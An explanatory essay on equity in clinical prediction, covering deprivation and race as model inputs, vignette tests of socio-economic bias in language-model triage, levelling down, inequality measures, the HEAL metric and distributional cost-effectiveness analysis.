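A deprivation score can be an input to a clinical prediction model as well as a way to group patients in an audit. Poor people often have more disease, so a model that leaves out poverty can underestimate their risk, even though leaving it out may seem fair. Whether equity requires a model to include a patient's circumstances depends on how the clinic uses the prediction and why those circumstances are associated with the outcome.

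### Deprivation as an input to a risk score

Doctors in England use QRISK to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes the third version, built from the records of 7.89 million patients. Its inputs include age, blood pressure, smoking and the Townsend deprivation score of the patient's neighbourhood. Greater deprivation raises the estimated risk. National guidance at the time classed a risk of 10% or more as high.

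Suppose two men have the same age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits. A model without the Townsend deprivation score estimates both men's risk at 9.5%. A model with the score estimates 8.8% for the Northside man and 10.6% for the Southside man, so only the Southside man crosses the threshold for treatment. If men like him have more heart attacks than their other measurements predict, including the score brings treatment to people who need it.

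The label supports that reading because Hippisley-Cox and colleagues counted cases from general practice, hospital and death records. A man who never saw his doctor would still be counted if he was admitted to hospital with a heart attack or died of one, so these records miss fewer cases among people with poor access to care than a single clinic's records would.

Scotland's ASSIGN score also includes deprivation, while the European SCORE2 does not. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* argues that leaving it out may widen the existing gap in heart disease. The Dutch finding that SCORE2 underperforms for people of low socio-economic status fits this argument but doesn't show that the missing variable is the cause.

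Because the Townsend score describes a neighbourhood, a poor man in Northside gets Northside's lower risk estimate. QRISK3's developers also excluded patients whose postcode had no Townsend score. Some of these patients had moved into newly built houses, but others were homeless, so the model was built without some of the most deprived people.

### When poverty lowers a score

Poor patients are less likely to receive care when poverty lowers the score used to allocate it. The US care management score trained on cost had this effect because patients with worse access to care had lower healthcare costs.

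Chakradeo and colleagues describe a US calculator from 2007 that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It gave lower estimates for African American and Hispanic women, and relying on it disproportionately steered non-White women towards another caesarean. These groups' lower success rates probably reflected differences in income, education and insurance. The developers removed race and ethnicity from the calculator in 2021.

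An evaluator can test any such variable by asking what action follows a higher score and whether the variable reflects need or past lack of access.

| Prediction | Effect of disadvantage on the score | What the clinic does | What the variable mostly carries | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (QRISK3) | Raises it | Offers treatment | Need | Use the variable |
| Cost of care | Lowers it | Withholds a programme place | Past lack of access | Change the label |
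| Successful vaginal birth | Lowers it | Steers the woman towards surgery | Social circumstances and past care | Don't use it to restrict her choice |
| Missed appointment | Raises it | Double-books, or offers transport | Present lack of access | Use it only to offer help |

The third row is the hardest because the lower chance may be real. Suppose vaginal birth succeeds for 60% of Southside women and 70% of Northside women because Southside's hospital is short of midwives. A model that doesn't include district might predict 65% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. A woman choosing how to give birth deserves the accurate figure, but the hospital should treat the 60% as a reason to hire midwives, not to discourage her from trying a vaginal birth.

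A higher risk score can lead to extra treatment, which helps only if the patient's risk is actually higher. An older US heart risk calculator put Black patients at higher risk than other patients with equivalent risk factors. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that this may lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients.

### Lessons from race in clinical calculators

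Researchers have studied race as a model input far more than deprivation. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined a model for colorectal cancer that uses patients' reported family history of the disease. The quality of that information varied by race. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

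In an invented example, a quarter of adults in each of two districts, Northside and Southside, have a close relative who had a particular cancer. These adults have a 10% risk of the cancer themselves, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Northside's records include every affected relative, but Southside's include only half of them.

| Adults with no recorded family history | Number | Expected cancers | Actual risk |
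|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 750 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Southside | 875 | 27.5 | 3.1% |
| Both | 1,625 | 42.5 | 2.6% |

A model that leaves out the district gives all 1,625 people a risk of 2.6%. If the clinic offers screening at a risk of 3% or higher, none of them gets it, including the 125 people in Southside with an unrecorded affected relative. If the model includes the district, the clinic offers screening to all 875 people in Southside. This is wasteful, because 750 of them have no affected relative, and asking people properly about their families would be better. Until someone does, including the district lets the clinic find cancers it would otherwise miss.

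*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer on several measures. Poorer patients may also know less about their relatives' diagnoses, particularly if those relatives rarely saw a doctor, but both studies concern race and neither tested this.

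However, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor, says that the race-free PREVENT equations for heart disease became the standard in March 2026. PREVENT can still account for social circumstances, because an optional version includes neighbourhood deprivation.

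The trade magazine For The Record cites a study of 48 clinical calculators, only seven of which had dropped race as a variable. Kidney specialists removed it from their main equation for estimating kidney function in 2021, but McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new version unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication too.

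The effect of removing race from a clinical equation depends on the equation. The old kidney equation made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay their care, so removing race gets some of them treated sooner. But fewer Black patients may get statins when race is removed from the old heart calculator, because it raised their estimated risk. Patients also still need access to the care that should follow a better estimate. *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, from Stanford Health Policy, concluded that changing the kidney equation is probably not enough to achieve health equity.

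An earlier version of UTICalc, a urinary infection calculator, offers a compromise. Anderson and colleagues describe how it included race but alerted doctors when race had determined a positive result. The developers later removed race from the calculator, in 2022. A risk score could similarly alert doctors when deprivation moves a patient across the threshold.

One objection to using race as a predictor is that it treats a social category as biology. Using deprivation avoids this objection, and deprivation has plausible links to heart disease through smoking, stress and housing. The case for using it is therefore stronger, as long as patients with higher scores receive more care.

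### The vignette test for language models

A risk score has fixed inputs, so its developer can decide whether to include deprivation, but a large language model reads whatever text it receives, which may mention that a patient sleeps in a shelter or has no insurance. Evaluators check the effect of such details with a vignette test, in which they ask the model for a recommendation on a written case, then change only the patient's income, housing or insurance and ask again.

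The test compares each case with itself, so differences in illness between rich and poor patients can't distort the result. It also needs no label, which avoids the problem of selective testing. But unless clinicians have agreed on the right answer, the test shows only that two answers differ, not which is worse.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases that another language model had written. Each case appeared once without a description of the patient's background and 23 times with a description, such as "high-income" or "unhoused". The models answered four questions, on urgency, further tests, place of treatment and mental health assessment.

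Income mainly affected testing. Across all nine models, patients labeled high-income got significantly more testing than patients without a label, and those labeled low-income got significantly less. On a scale from 0 (no tests) to 3 (advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan), a high-income label raised the average score of one model, Qwen-2-72B, by 0.22. Homelessness raised the chance that a model would recommend hospital admission or, most strongly, a mental health assessment.

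Omar and colleagues published a larger version in 2025, with 1,000 cases and over 1.7 million responses. The income pattern appeared again, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that it held after correction for the many comparisons. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend, and that special prompts reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

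This is good evidence that an income label alone can change which tests a model recommends. It is weaker evidence of harm to low-income patients, since some of the extra scans recommended for high-income patients may have been unnecessary.

### Tests on newer models

*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three newer models on one set of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can indicate raised pressure in the skull, which needs urgent assessment in anyone.

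| Model | Lowest rate of referral to the emergency room | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% ("nicer" postcode) | 73% (uninsured or in public housing) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |

Two of the models recommended the emergency room more often for poorer patients. GPT-5.4-mini's results have no clear direction, because its lowest and highest rates were both for uninsured patients. Each figure comes from only 30 responses.

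Wong then gave the models only a ZIP code and collected at least 80 responses for each. Gemini referred 75.1% of patients from poor areas and 63.7% of those from rich ones, and the gap was in the same direction in all six pairs of areas. The other two models showed no reliable difference. None of Gemini's 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the gap. Telling Gemini to disregard where the patient lived cut the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 5.8.

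*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. Ten models assigned each child one of five urgency levels, first from the clinical notes alone and then with one phrase added. The prompt included an instruction to ignore social details. The table shows how often adding a phrase changed the level assigned by one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

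| Phrase added | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |

Stable and unstable housing changed almost the same share of answers but in opposite directions, so a single rate of change would hide the effect. Both insurance phrases mostly lowered urgency, and the phrase for insured children did so more often. An evaluator who tested only "no insurance" would miss this and might conclude that the model penalises uninsured children.

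Larger models were not more stable. GPT-OSS-120B changed 57% of its answers when Aljohani and colleagues added a socio-economic phrase, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. After further training on triage cases, Qwen2.5-7B changed only 5%. To check that it hadn't just learned to ignore added text, the researchers added clinical findings that should raise urgency. When they added a seizure on arrival, the retrained model raised the urgency of every case. Its answers may still be unfair, because it learned from nurses' decisions, which may favour some patients.

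Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses each case, hoping that errors will cancel out. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this with 120 real emergency cases, five families of models and four ways of sharing answers within a team. It varied the patient's race or sex, but not income. All 20 combinations gave the Black version of a patient more urgent triage on average. The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level, so even the largest equals moving about 7 patients in 100 by one level.

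Hiding race from the final step hardly changed the gaps, because the earlier answers already reflected its effect. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from everything the team read eliminated the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing income or housing in the same way would also take away facts the team may need to plan a patient's care.

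Labels are also an artificial way to convey poverty. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 medical exam cases in different voices, including one that reflected the patient's socio-economic background. Models were less accurate when patients described the illness in their own words, even when the text also contained the full original case. Exam questions have correct answers, so the lower accuracy is evidence of worse quality, not just inconsistency. A model that passes a test that uses labels may still serve poorer patients badly because of how they describe their symptoms.

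### Whether the answer should ever change

Most vignette tests assume that an ideal model would give every version of a patient the same answer. This is reasonable for a triage level but not for a full plan of care. A homeless man with diabetes and an infected foot needs the same examination, blood tests and imaging as a man with a house, but he can't follow advice to rest at home, keep his insulin in the fridge and change the dressing daily. He may need a bed in a medical shelter, somewhere to store his insulin and a nurse who can find him.

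Tailoring means changing how care is delivered so that a patient can benefit from it as much as anyone else with the same illness. Withholding means leaving out assessment or treatment the patient needs, and it can look like tailoring. For example, if a model recommends no scan because a patient probably won't return for the appointment, he gets a less thorough work-up because of an access problem. A tailored plan would get the scan done before he leaves.

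*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of seven sets of medical questions designed to expose biased answers. Some of the questions come in pairs that differ only in a detail about the patient. Human reviewers first consider whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ, then judge the model's answers.

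Circumstances can also justify a more extensive work-up. Tuberculosis is more common among homeless people, so a homeless patient with a cough may need a test that a housed patient with a cough doesn't. The same reasoning justifies including deprivation in QRISK. It does not justify a mental health assessment for every homeless patient with a sprained ankle.

Wong considers whether differences in access to care could justify sending uninsured patients to the emergency room more often. US emergency departments have a legal duty to treat people who can't pay, and advice to see a specialist next week doesn't help someone who can't get an appointment. But Wong objects that a ZIP code doesn't show whether a particular patient can get an appointment, and that patients can't correct an assumption they never see. The symptoms were also urgent for everyone, so Gemini's failure was referring only 58%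 to 72% of patients from each rich area, which differences in access can't justify.

### Separating tailoring from withholding

An evaluation can separate justified from unjustified changes in a recommendation if clinicians write two lists for each case before they see any output. The first contains the core care that the illness requires in any patient, including its urgency, tests and treatment. The second contains the changes that a particular circumstance justifies, such as arranging a place to store insulin. The evaluator then scores the output for each version of the case against both lists.

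Suppose three models each answer 100 cases, once for a housed patient and once for a homeless one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core care complete, housed version | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Core care complete, homeless version | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Plan suits a homeless patient | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Answer differs between versions | 10 | 85 | 80 |

A test that counts only changed answers would rank Model A first and show little difference between B and C. The two lists show that A ignores housing, B omits core care for 30 more homeless patients than housed ones, and C tailors its plans without withholding anything.

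The published tests suggest several refinements. An evaluator should repeat each question, since one of the ten models Aljohani and colleagues tested rarely gave the same answer five times in a row. Besides explicit labels, the cases should include indirect signs of poverty, such as a ZIP code or the way a patient speaks. Some cases should also include a clinical finding that ought to change the answer. If a team of models makes the recommendation, the evaluator should test the whole team.

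Clinicians won't always agree on which list an item belongs to. For example, a doctor might admit a homeless woman with pneumonia who could have recovered at home if she had housing. Admission is then both part of her treatment and a response to her lack of housing. For such items, evaluators could allow a model to recommend more care for the homeless version of a patient than for the housed version, but not less. They would still have to check the housed version's care against the core list, because a model could otherwise pass by recommending too little care for housed patients, as Gemini did for patients from rich areas.

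## What would count as an equitable outcome

Even if a model recommends suitable care for every patient, poor people may still die younger than rich ones. Judging its effect on health equity therefore requires deciding what pattern of health across groups would count as success. Suppose a disease kills 20 in every 1,000 adults a year in Southside and 10 in every 1,000 in Northside, and the health service can buy one of two tools that detect it earlier.

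| Deaths per 1,000 adults | Southside | Northside | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Tool A | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Tool B | 18 | 10 | 8 | 1.8 |

With 1,000 adults in each district, Tool A prevents seven deaths a year and Tool B prevents two. Both districts are healthier under A than under B, but anyone who compares the tools by the gap between districts will choose B, whether they measure the gap as a difference or a ratio.

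### Five measures of inequality

The absolute gap is the death rate in the worse-off group minus the rate in the better-off group. The relative gap is the first rate divided by the second. Tool A narrows the absolute gap from 10 to 9 because it prevents four deaths in Southside and three in Northside. It widens the relative gap because it prevents 30% of Northside's deaths but only 20% of Southside's. The absolute gap is better for measuring how many extra people die in Southside, and the relative gap is better for checking whether Southside's death rate is falling by as large a proportion as Northside's.

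Relative gaps also depend on whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. Without a tool, 990 people per 1,000 survive in Northside and 980 in Southside, a ratio of 1.010. Under Tool A the figures are 993 and 984, and the ratio falls to 1.009. Tool A therefore widens the relative gap in deaths but narrows the relative gap in survival.

Both gaps compare only two groups. The slope index of inequality uses the whole population. It is the difference between the two ends of a straight line fitted by rank, where the poorest person ranks 0 and the richest ranks 1. Southside's midpoint is 0.25 and Northside's is 0.75, so the districts are 0.5 apart. The line runs the full distance from 0 to 1, so the index is twice the absolute gap.

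The concentration index is a relative measure that also uses everyone's rank:

Concentration index = 2 × covariance(death rate, rank) ÷ average death rate

The concentration index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means deaths are concentrated among the poor. For two districts of equal size, it equals one half minus the poorer district's share of all deaths. Southside, the poorer district, has 20 of the 30 deaths, so the index is 0.50 − 0.67, or −0.17.

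The Atkinson index applies to something good, such as survival or years of healthy life. It starts from the equally distributed equivalent, the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual unequal distribution:

Equally distributed equivalent = [average of h^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

Atkinson index = 1 − equally distributed equivalent ÷ average of h

Here h is each person's health and ε is the strength of the analyst's aversion to inequality. If ε is 0, only the average matters and the index is always 0. If ε is 1, the analyst uses the geometric mean instead. The other four measures also involve value judgements, but this one requires the analyst to state the judgement as a number.

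| Measure | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap (deaths per 1,000) | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Relative gap | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Slope index (deaths per 1,000) | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Concentration index | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Atkinson index of survival, ε = 11 | 0.00014 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 |

Tool A reduces inequality on some of the five measures but not on others, while Tool B is the more equal of the two on all five. Choosing a more sophisticated measure of inequality therefore doesn't help, and the death rates in each district have to appear beside whichever measure is used.

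### Levelling down

A health service that replaced Tool A with Tool B would be levelling down, because it would narrow the gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often do this without noticing, because most fairness methods aim only to make a number equal between groups.

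Their example is an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in White ones. The developer first changes the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and the developer stops when further false alarms would be unacceptable. The developer can close the remaining gap by changing some White patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk", but this finds no more cancers in Black patients and leaves some White patients with cancer undiagnosed.

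Software that equalizes sensitivity lowers it in the better-served group as well as raising it in the worse-served one. Equal sensitivity does not specify a level, so 60% in both groups satisfies it as well as 90% does, and developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the condition. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. Raising sensitivity a little in one group and lowering it a little in the other therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-served group all the way.

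As an alternative to parity, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate that every group must reach. The table compares two versions of this minimum with a typical parity method, using a hypothetical model whose sensitivity is 90% in Northside and 80% in Southside.

| Version | Northside's sensitivity | Southside's sensitivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
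| Equal sensitivity at the least cost in accuracy | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Minimum of 84% | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Minimum of 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The second and third versions find the same number of ill people in Southside, but the second misses six more of the 100 ill people in Northside than the third does. A developer who reports only the gap between the two areas will make the second version look better than the third.

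Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both achieved parity partly by reducing the better-off group's rate. They also cite an analysis of computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity for every group. None of this evidence is clinical, and the toolkit examples used census and credit records. But in hospital experiments by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, stronger penalties for unequal error rates usually made a model worse for everyone, which suggests that the same problem can happen in medicine.

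Developers can enforce a minimum rate by giving each group its own decision threshold. They then discard any version if another has both higher accuracy and a higher minimum rate. This method permits a loss to one group only if another group cannot gain without it. In a demonstration on census data, it raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to match that for men, without lowering the men's rate.

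Proponents of levelling up tend to understate its drawbacks. A developer who raises Southside's sensitivity by lowering its threshold also sends more healthy people for scans and biopsies, which can leave Southside worse off overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary treatment can do serious harm, and they leave the choice of minimum to local discussion. Better inputs or labels would raise sensitivity without sending more healthy people for tests, so they are preferable to a lower threshold where feasible.

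### Whether levelling down is ever right

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters. A strict egalitarian would have to prefer Tool B to Tool A. Many people find this absurd because they think an outcome can't be better unless it is better for somebody, which philosophers call the person-affecting view. Most egalitarians avoid the objection by valuing welfare as well as equality, so they can accept that Tool B is better in one respect and still reject it overall.

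Taking something away from everyone can also insult the people equality was meant to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and White residents then had equal access only because neither group could use the pools.

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow two possible justifications for making a better-off group worse off. The first is that doing so removes an entrenched advantage in something scarce. A US college that gives most of its sports budget to prestigious men's teams can't afford to spend as much on everyone, so it has to cut the men's budget to fund the women's. The second is protest. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer might similarly weaken a model for the best-served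 group so that nobody could sell it until it worked for the rest.

Neither justification fits most clinical models well. Missing cancers in Northside does not help the model detect more in Southside, and the protest would harm patients whose cancers go undiagnosed. A developer who wants to stop the sale of an unequal model can refuse to release it. The scarcity argument is stronger when a score allocates a fixed number of places, but then Southside gains the places Northside loses, so the change is no longer levelling down.

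### Equality, priority and a decent minimum

A health service that rejects Tool B could still aim for several targets, which differ most when one group can gain only if another loses. Suppose the service can also buy Tool C, which would result in 15 deaths per 1,000 in Southside and 9 in Northside. Compared with Tool A, Tool C would prevent one more death per 1,000 in Southside and two fewer in Northside.

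| Target | Tool it selects |
|---|---|
| Fewest deaths in total | A (23 deaths, against 24 for C and 28 for B) |
| Equal outcomes | None |
| Smallest gap | C |
| Best result for the worst-off group (maximin) | C |
| Priority to the worse off | C, if a death prevented in Southside counts more than twice as much |
| At most 16 deaths per 1,000 in any district | A or C |

Equal outcomes are a useful reference point because they require no theory of which differences are acceptable. But they are almost useless for testing a single tool, because no model changes people's housing or work, so every tool would fail. Requiring a tool only to narrow the gap in outcomes is more realistic, but Tool B shows that this can't be the only goal.

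Priority to the worse off means giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. It never favours levelling down, because it still counts harm to Northside as a loss. The difficulty is deciding how much extra weight to give. Someone who counts a death prevented in Southside one and a half times as much as one prevented in Northside will choose Tool A, while someone who counts it three times as much will choose Tool C.

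A definition of an equitable outcome also has to specify who is worse off. Cookson (2024) warns that reducing health inequality can conflict with prioritising severe illness. If a disease is fatal but mostly affects the rich, giving priority to the sickest patients directs money to the richer Northside, while giving priority to people with the least health over their lives directs it to the poorer Southside.

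Maximin is the extreme case, in which only the worst-off group counts. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls. Under maximin, a tool that prevented one more death in Southside would be preferable even if 50 more people died in Northside, as long as Southside remained worse off. Maximin is also unreliable with small samples. Matos and colleagues advise caution with worst-group recall, a fairness metric equal to the lowest sensitivity of any group, because the lowest figure may come from a tiny group whose result is mostly chance.

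The last target, a decent minimum, allows any inequality as long as no group falls below a set level. This suits a public service that has to state what it owes every resident. But which options are acceptable depends largely on the level chosen. With a maximum of 20 deaths per 1,000, all three tools would be acceptable, and so would buying none of them. With a maximum of 15, only Tool C would be.

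Tool C is a reasonable choice and Tool B is not, because Southside residents gain from C but not from B. Both tools have smaller gaps than Tool A, so a gap measure can't detect this difference. An evaluator should therefore compare each group's outcomes with what the best available alternative would give that group and, if any group loses, ask who benefits.

### Equal outcomes, performance and allocation

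*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) sets out three kinds of equality that a model could aim for.

| Aim | What has to be equal | When an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | The benefit to patients' health | Only after deployment |
| Equal performance | Sensitivity, error rates or positive predictive value | Before deployment, if the labels are sound |
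| Equal allocation | The share of patients selected, sometimes after adjustment for illness | Before deployment |

Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal outcomes the most important and divide them into two forms. The weaker form requires both groups to benefit similarly from the model, while the stronger requires both to benefit and the disparity between them to shrink. They give no formula for either form, and neither does an OECD catalogue of AI metrics that repeats their wording under "equal patient outcomes".

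Without a formula, the verdict on Tool A is unclear. It prevents a similar number of deaths per 1,000 in each area, four in Southside and three in Northside, but the percentage cuts in the death rate, 20% and 30%, are arguably not similar. Tool A meets the stronger form if the disparity is measured as an absolute gap and fails if it is measured as a ratio. Tool B fails both forms because Northside gains nothing. Rejecting Tool B seems right, but the same rule would reject a tool that cut Southside's deaths from 20 to 14 per 1,000 and left Northside's at 10. A programme designed only for the disadvantaged group can't satisfy a rule that everyone must benefit, so the rule should require only that nobody is made worse off.

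Equal performance does not guarantee equal outcomes. If a tool finds 80% of ill people in both districts, but treatment works for half of those it finds in Northside and a quarter in Southside, it helps 40% of ill people in Northside and 20% in Southside. Rajkomar and colleagues point out that clinicians can also change the result. Clinicians who know the model serves a group badly may watch that group more closely and make up for some of the model's errors. If a developer equalises sensitivity by lowering the threshold for one group, the extra false alarms may lead clinicians to ignore alerts about those patients.

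An accurate model can also direct help to the wrong patients. In an example based on a case at University of Chicago Medicine, a hospital wants to predict which inpatients could go home soonest, so that its case managers can prevent delays for them. Patients from poor or mostly African American ZIP codes tend to stay longer, so an accurate prediction would direct the case managers to patients from richer, mostly White neighbourhoods. Comparing who gets a case manager would reveal this problem, even though checking the error rates would not.

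Equal allocation also has a weakness. Suppose doctors have sent too few African American women with chest pain for an urgent heart procedure. A model trained on those decisions will repeat the error, and choosing patients at equal rates across groups could correct it. But it could also summon the heart team for more women who don't need the procedure, and doctors who already doubted that these women needed it may dismiss the model's advice. Rajkomar and colleagues accept that the net effect on disparities is uncertain. They suggest monitoring outcomes after deployment, possibly with a trial that introduces the model at one site after another.

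### HEAL: performance weighed against existing health

Google researchers have tried to connect a model's performance to health equity without waiting for outcomes. Their framework, Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance (HEAL), starts from the idea that a tool should work best for the groups whose health is worst. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe four steps:

1. Identify the factors associated with health inequities, such as race or sex, and choose a measure of the tool's performance.
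2. Measure the existing differences in health between the groups.
3. Measure the tool's performance in each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that performance runs opposite to health.

The fourth step produces the HEAL metric. *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)* (Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that R is positive, where R is the rank correlation between health and performance with its sign reversed. R is positive if groups with poorer health tend to get better performance. To estimate the probability, the researchers draw many random samples from the test cases, calculate R in each, and count how often it is positive.

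The researchers tested a model that uses three photographs, basic facts about the patient and a short medical history to sort skin problems into 288 conditions. The test set contained 5,420 cases from US primary care and Australian skin cancer clinics, chosen to include enough patients of each race, sex and age group. The model was counted as correct if its top three suggestions included the diagnosis that three dermatologists considered most likely. The researchers measured existing health in each racial or ethnic group by years of life lost to skin conditions. For sex and age groups, they used disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people live with a disability to the years lost through early death.

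| Groups compared | Conditions | HEAL metric |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | All | 80.5% |
| Sex | All | 92.1% |
| Age | All | 0.0% |
| Age | Skin cancers | 73.8% |

The failure by age came from conditions other than cancer. These conditions harmed the health of people aged 70 and over the most, but the model did not perform better for them.

Schaekermann and Horn call the model "80.5% likely to perform equitably" across racial groups, but the figure is only the likelihood that the model tends to perform better for groups in worse health. The metric doesn't measure how much better. A model that was right for 81% of the less healthy of two groups and 80% of the other would score close to 100% if the test set were large enough, and so would a model that was right for 95% and 80%. With a small test set, a model that performed equally well for both sexes would still score 92% or more about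 one time in twelve by chance.

Schaekermann and Horn also show how a developer could game the HEAL metric. In their example, group A has worse health than group B. The first model is right for 75% of group A and 70% of group B, while the second is right for 75% of group A and 80% of group B. The first model scores higher on the HEAL metric, although it is no better for group A and worse for group B. This is levelling down again, which a metric that compares only ranks can't rule out.

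They therefore pair the metric with a Pareto condition, which forbids any change to the model that makes performance or outcomes worse for any group. The condition blocks a move from the second model to the first, but its effect depends on the starting point. If the health service has no tool, both Tool A and Tool B satisfy the condition. If it already has Tool A, the condition also forbids a change to Tool C, because Northside would lose two lives while Southside gained one. This protects whatever advantage Northside already has. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, which allows a loss for one group if another group's gain requires it.

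Matos and colleagues link the metric to reparation for past inequities, which a society may want to promote, but warn that the external health data could seem arbitrary and that the metric still needs validation. The choice of data could change the order of the groups, because years of life lost give most weight to fatal cancers, whereas years lived with a disability would also bring in eczema and psoriasis.

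Researchers also disagree about the underlying aim. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend "affirmative algorithms", which perform better for disadvantaged groups and so violate the usual fairness metrics. They argue that the fairness of a model's decisions is the wrong thing to judge morally. Hoche and colleagues reply to such views that a performance difference needs ethical scrutiny even when it favours a disadvantaged group. Both positions are compatible with making a model more accurate for Southside without making Northside worse off, and developers should look for that kind of improvement first.

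HEAL has two larger limits for evaluating socio-economic equity. First, the case study compared groups by race, sex and age, but not by socio-economic status, although Schaekermann and Horn mention that people of lower socio-economic status have worse skin cancer outcomes. Second, the framework does not estimate any effect on health. Schaekermann and Horn say this would require a causal account of the steps in care before and after the model's use.

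### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Health economists can use distributional cost-effectiveness analysis to estimate a programme's effects on both health and its distribution. Standard cost-effectiveness analysis adds up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how healthy they are, and heorlytics' *Introduction to Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* notes that it values a QALY equally whoever gains it. The distributional method estimates the gains for each socio-economic group, as well as who loses when the health service pays for the new programme by cutting something else.

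Those losses can reverse the result. Suppose each death that Tool A prevents adds ten QALYs, so Southside gains 40 and Northside 30. The tool costs £600,000, and the health service could have bought a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. Buying Tool A therefore displaces care that would have added 40 QALYs.

| QALYs | Southside | Northside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained from Tool A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Net gain if the districts share the losses equally | 20 | 10 | 30 |
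| Net gain if Southside bears 28 of the 40 lost | 12 | 18 | 30 |

A tool that saves more lives in Southside than in Northside ends up helping Northside more overall if Southside's residents relied more on the care it displaced. Clinical studies of the tool can't detect this because the patients who lose care are not the ones studied.

Something similar seems to happen with England's screening programme for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery). *Population health and health inequality impacts of the national abdominal aortic aneurysm screening* (Premji et al., 2025) estimated a net gain of 317 QALYs across the population, but in the most deprived areas the health lost through displaced care exceeded the health gained from screening.

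The next step is to decide whether a gain in total health is worth a wider gap between groups. Analysts add each group's net gain to its existing lifetime health, then calculate the equally distributed equivalent with and without the programme. *Synthesized economic evidence on the cost-effectiveness of screening familial hypercholesterolemia* puts baseline quality-adjusted life expectancy in England at 63.21 years in the most deprived fifth of areas and 75.00 in the least deprived. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* reports an inequality-aversion parameter (ε) of 11 from surveys of the English public.

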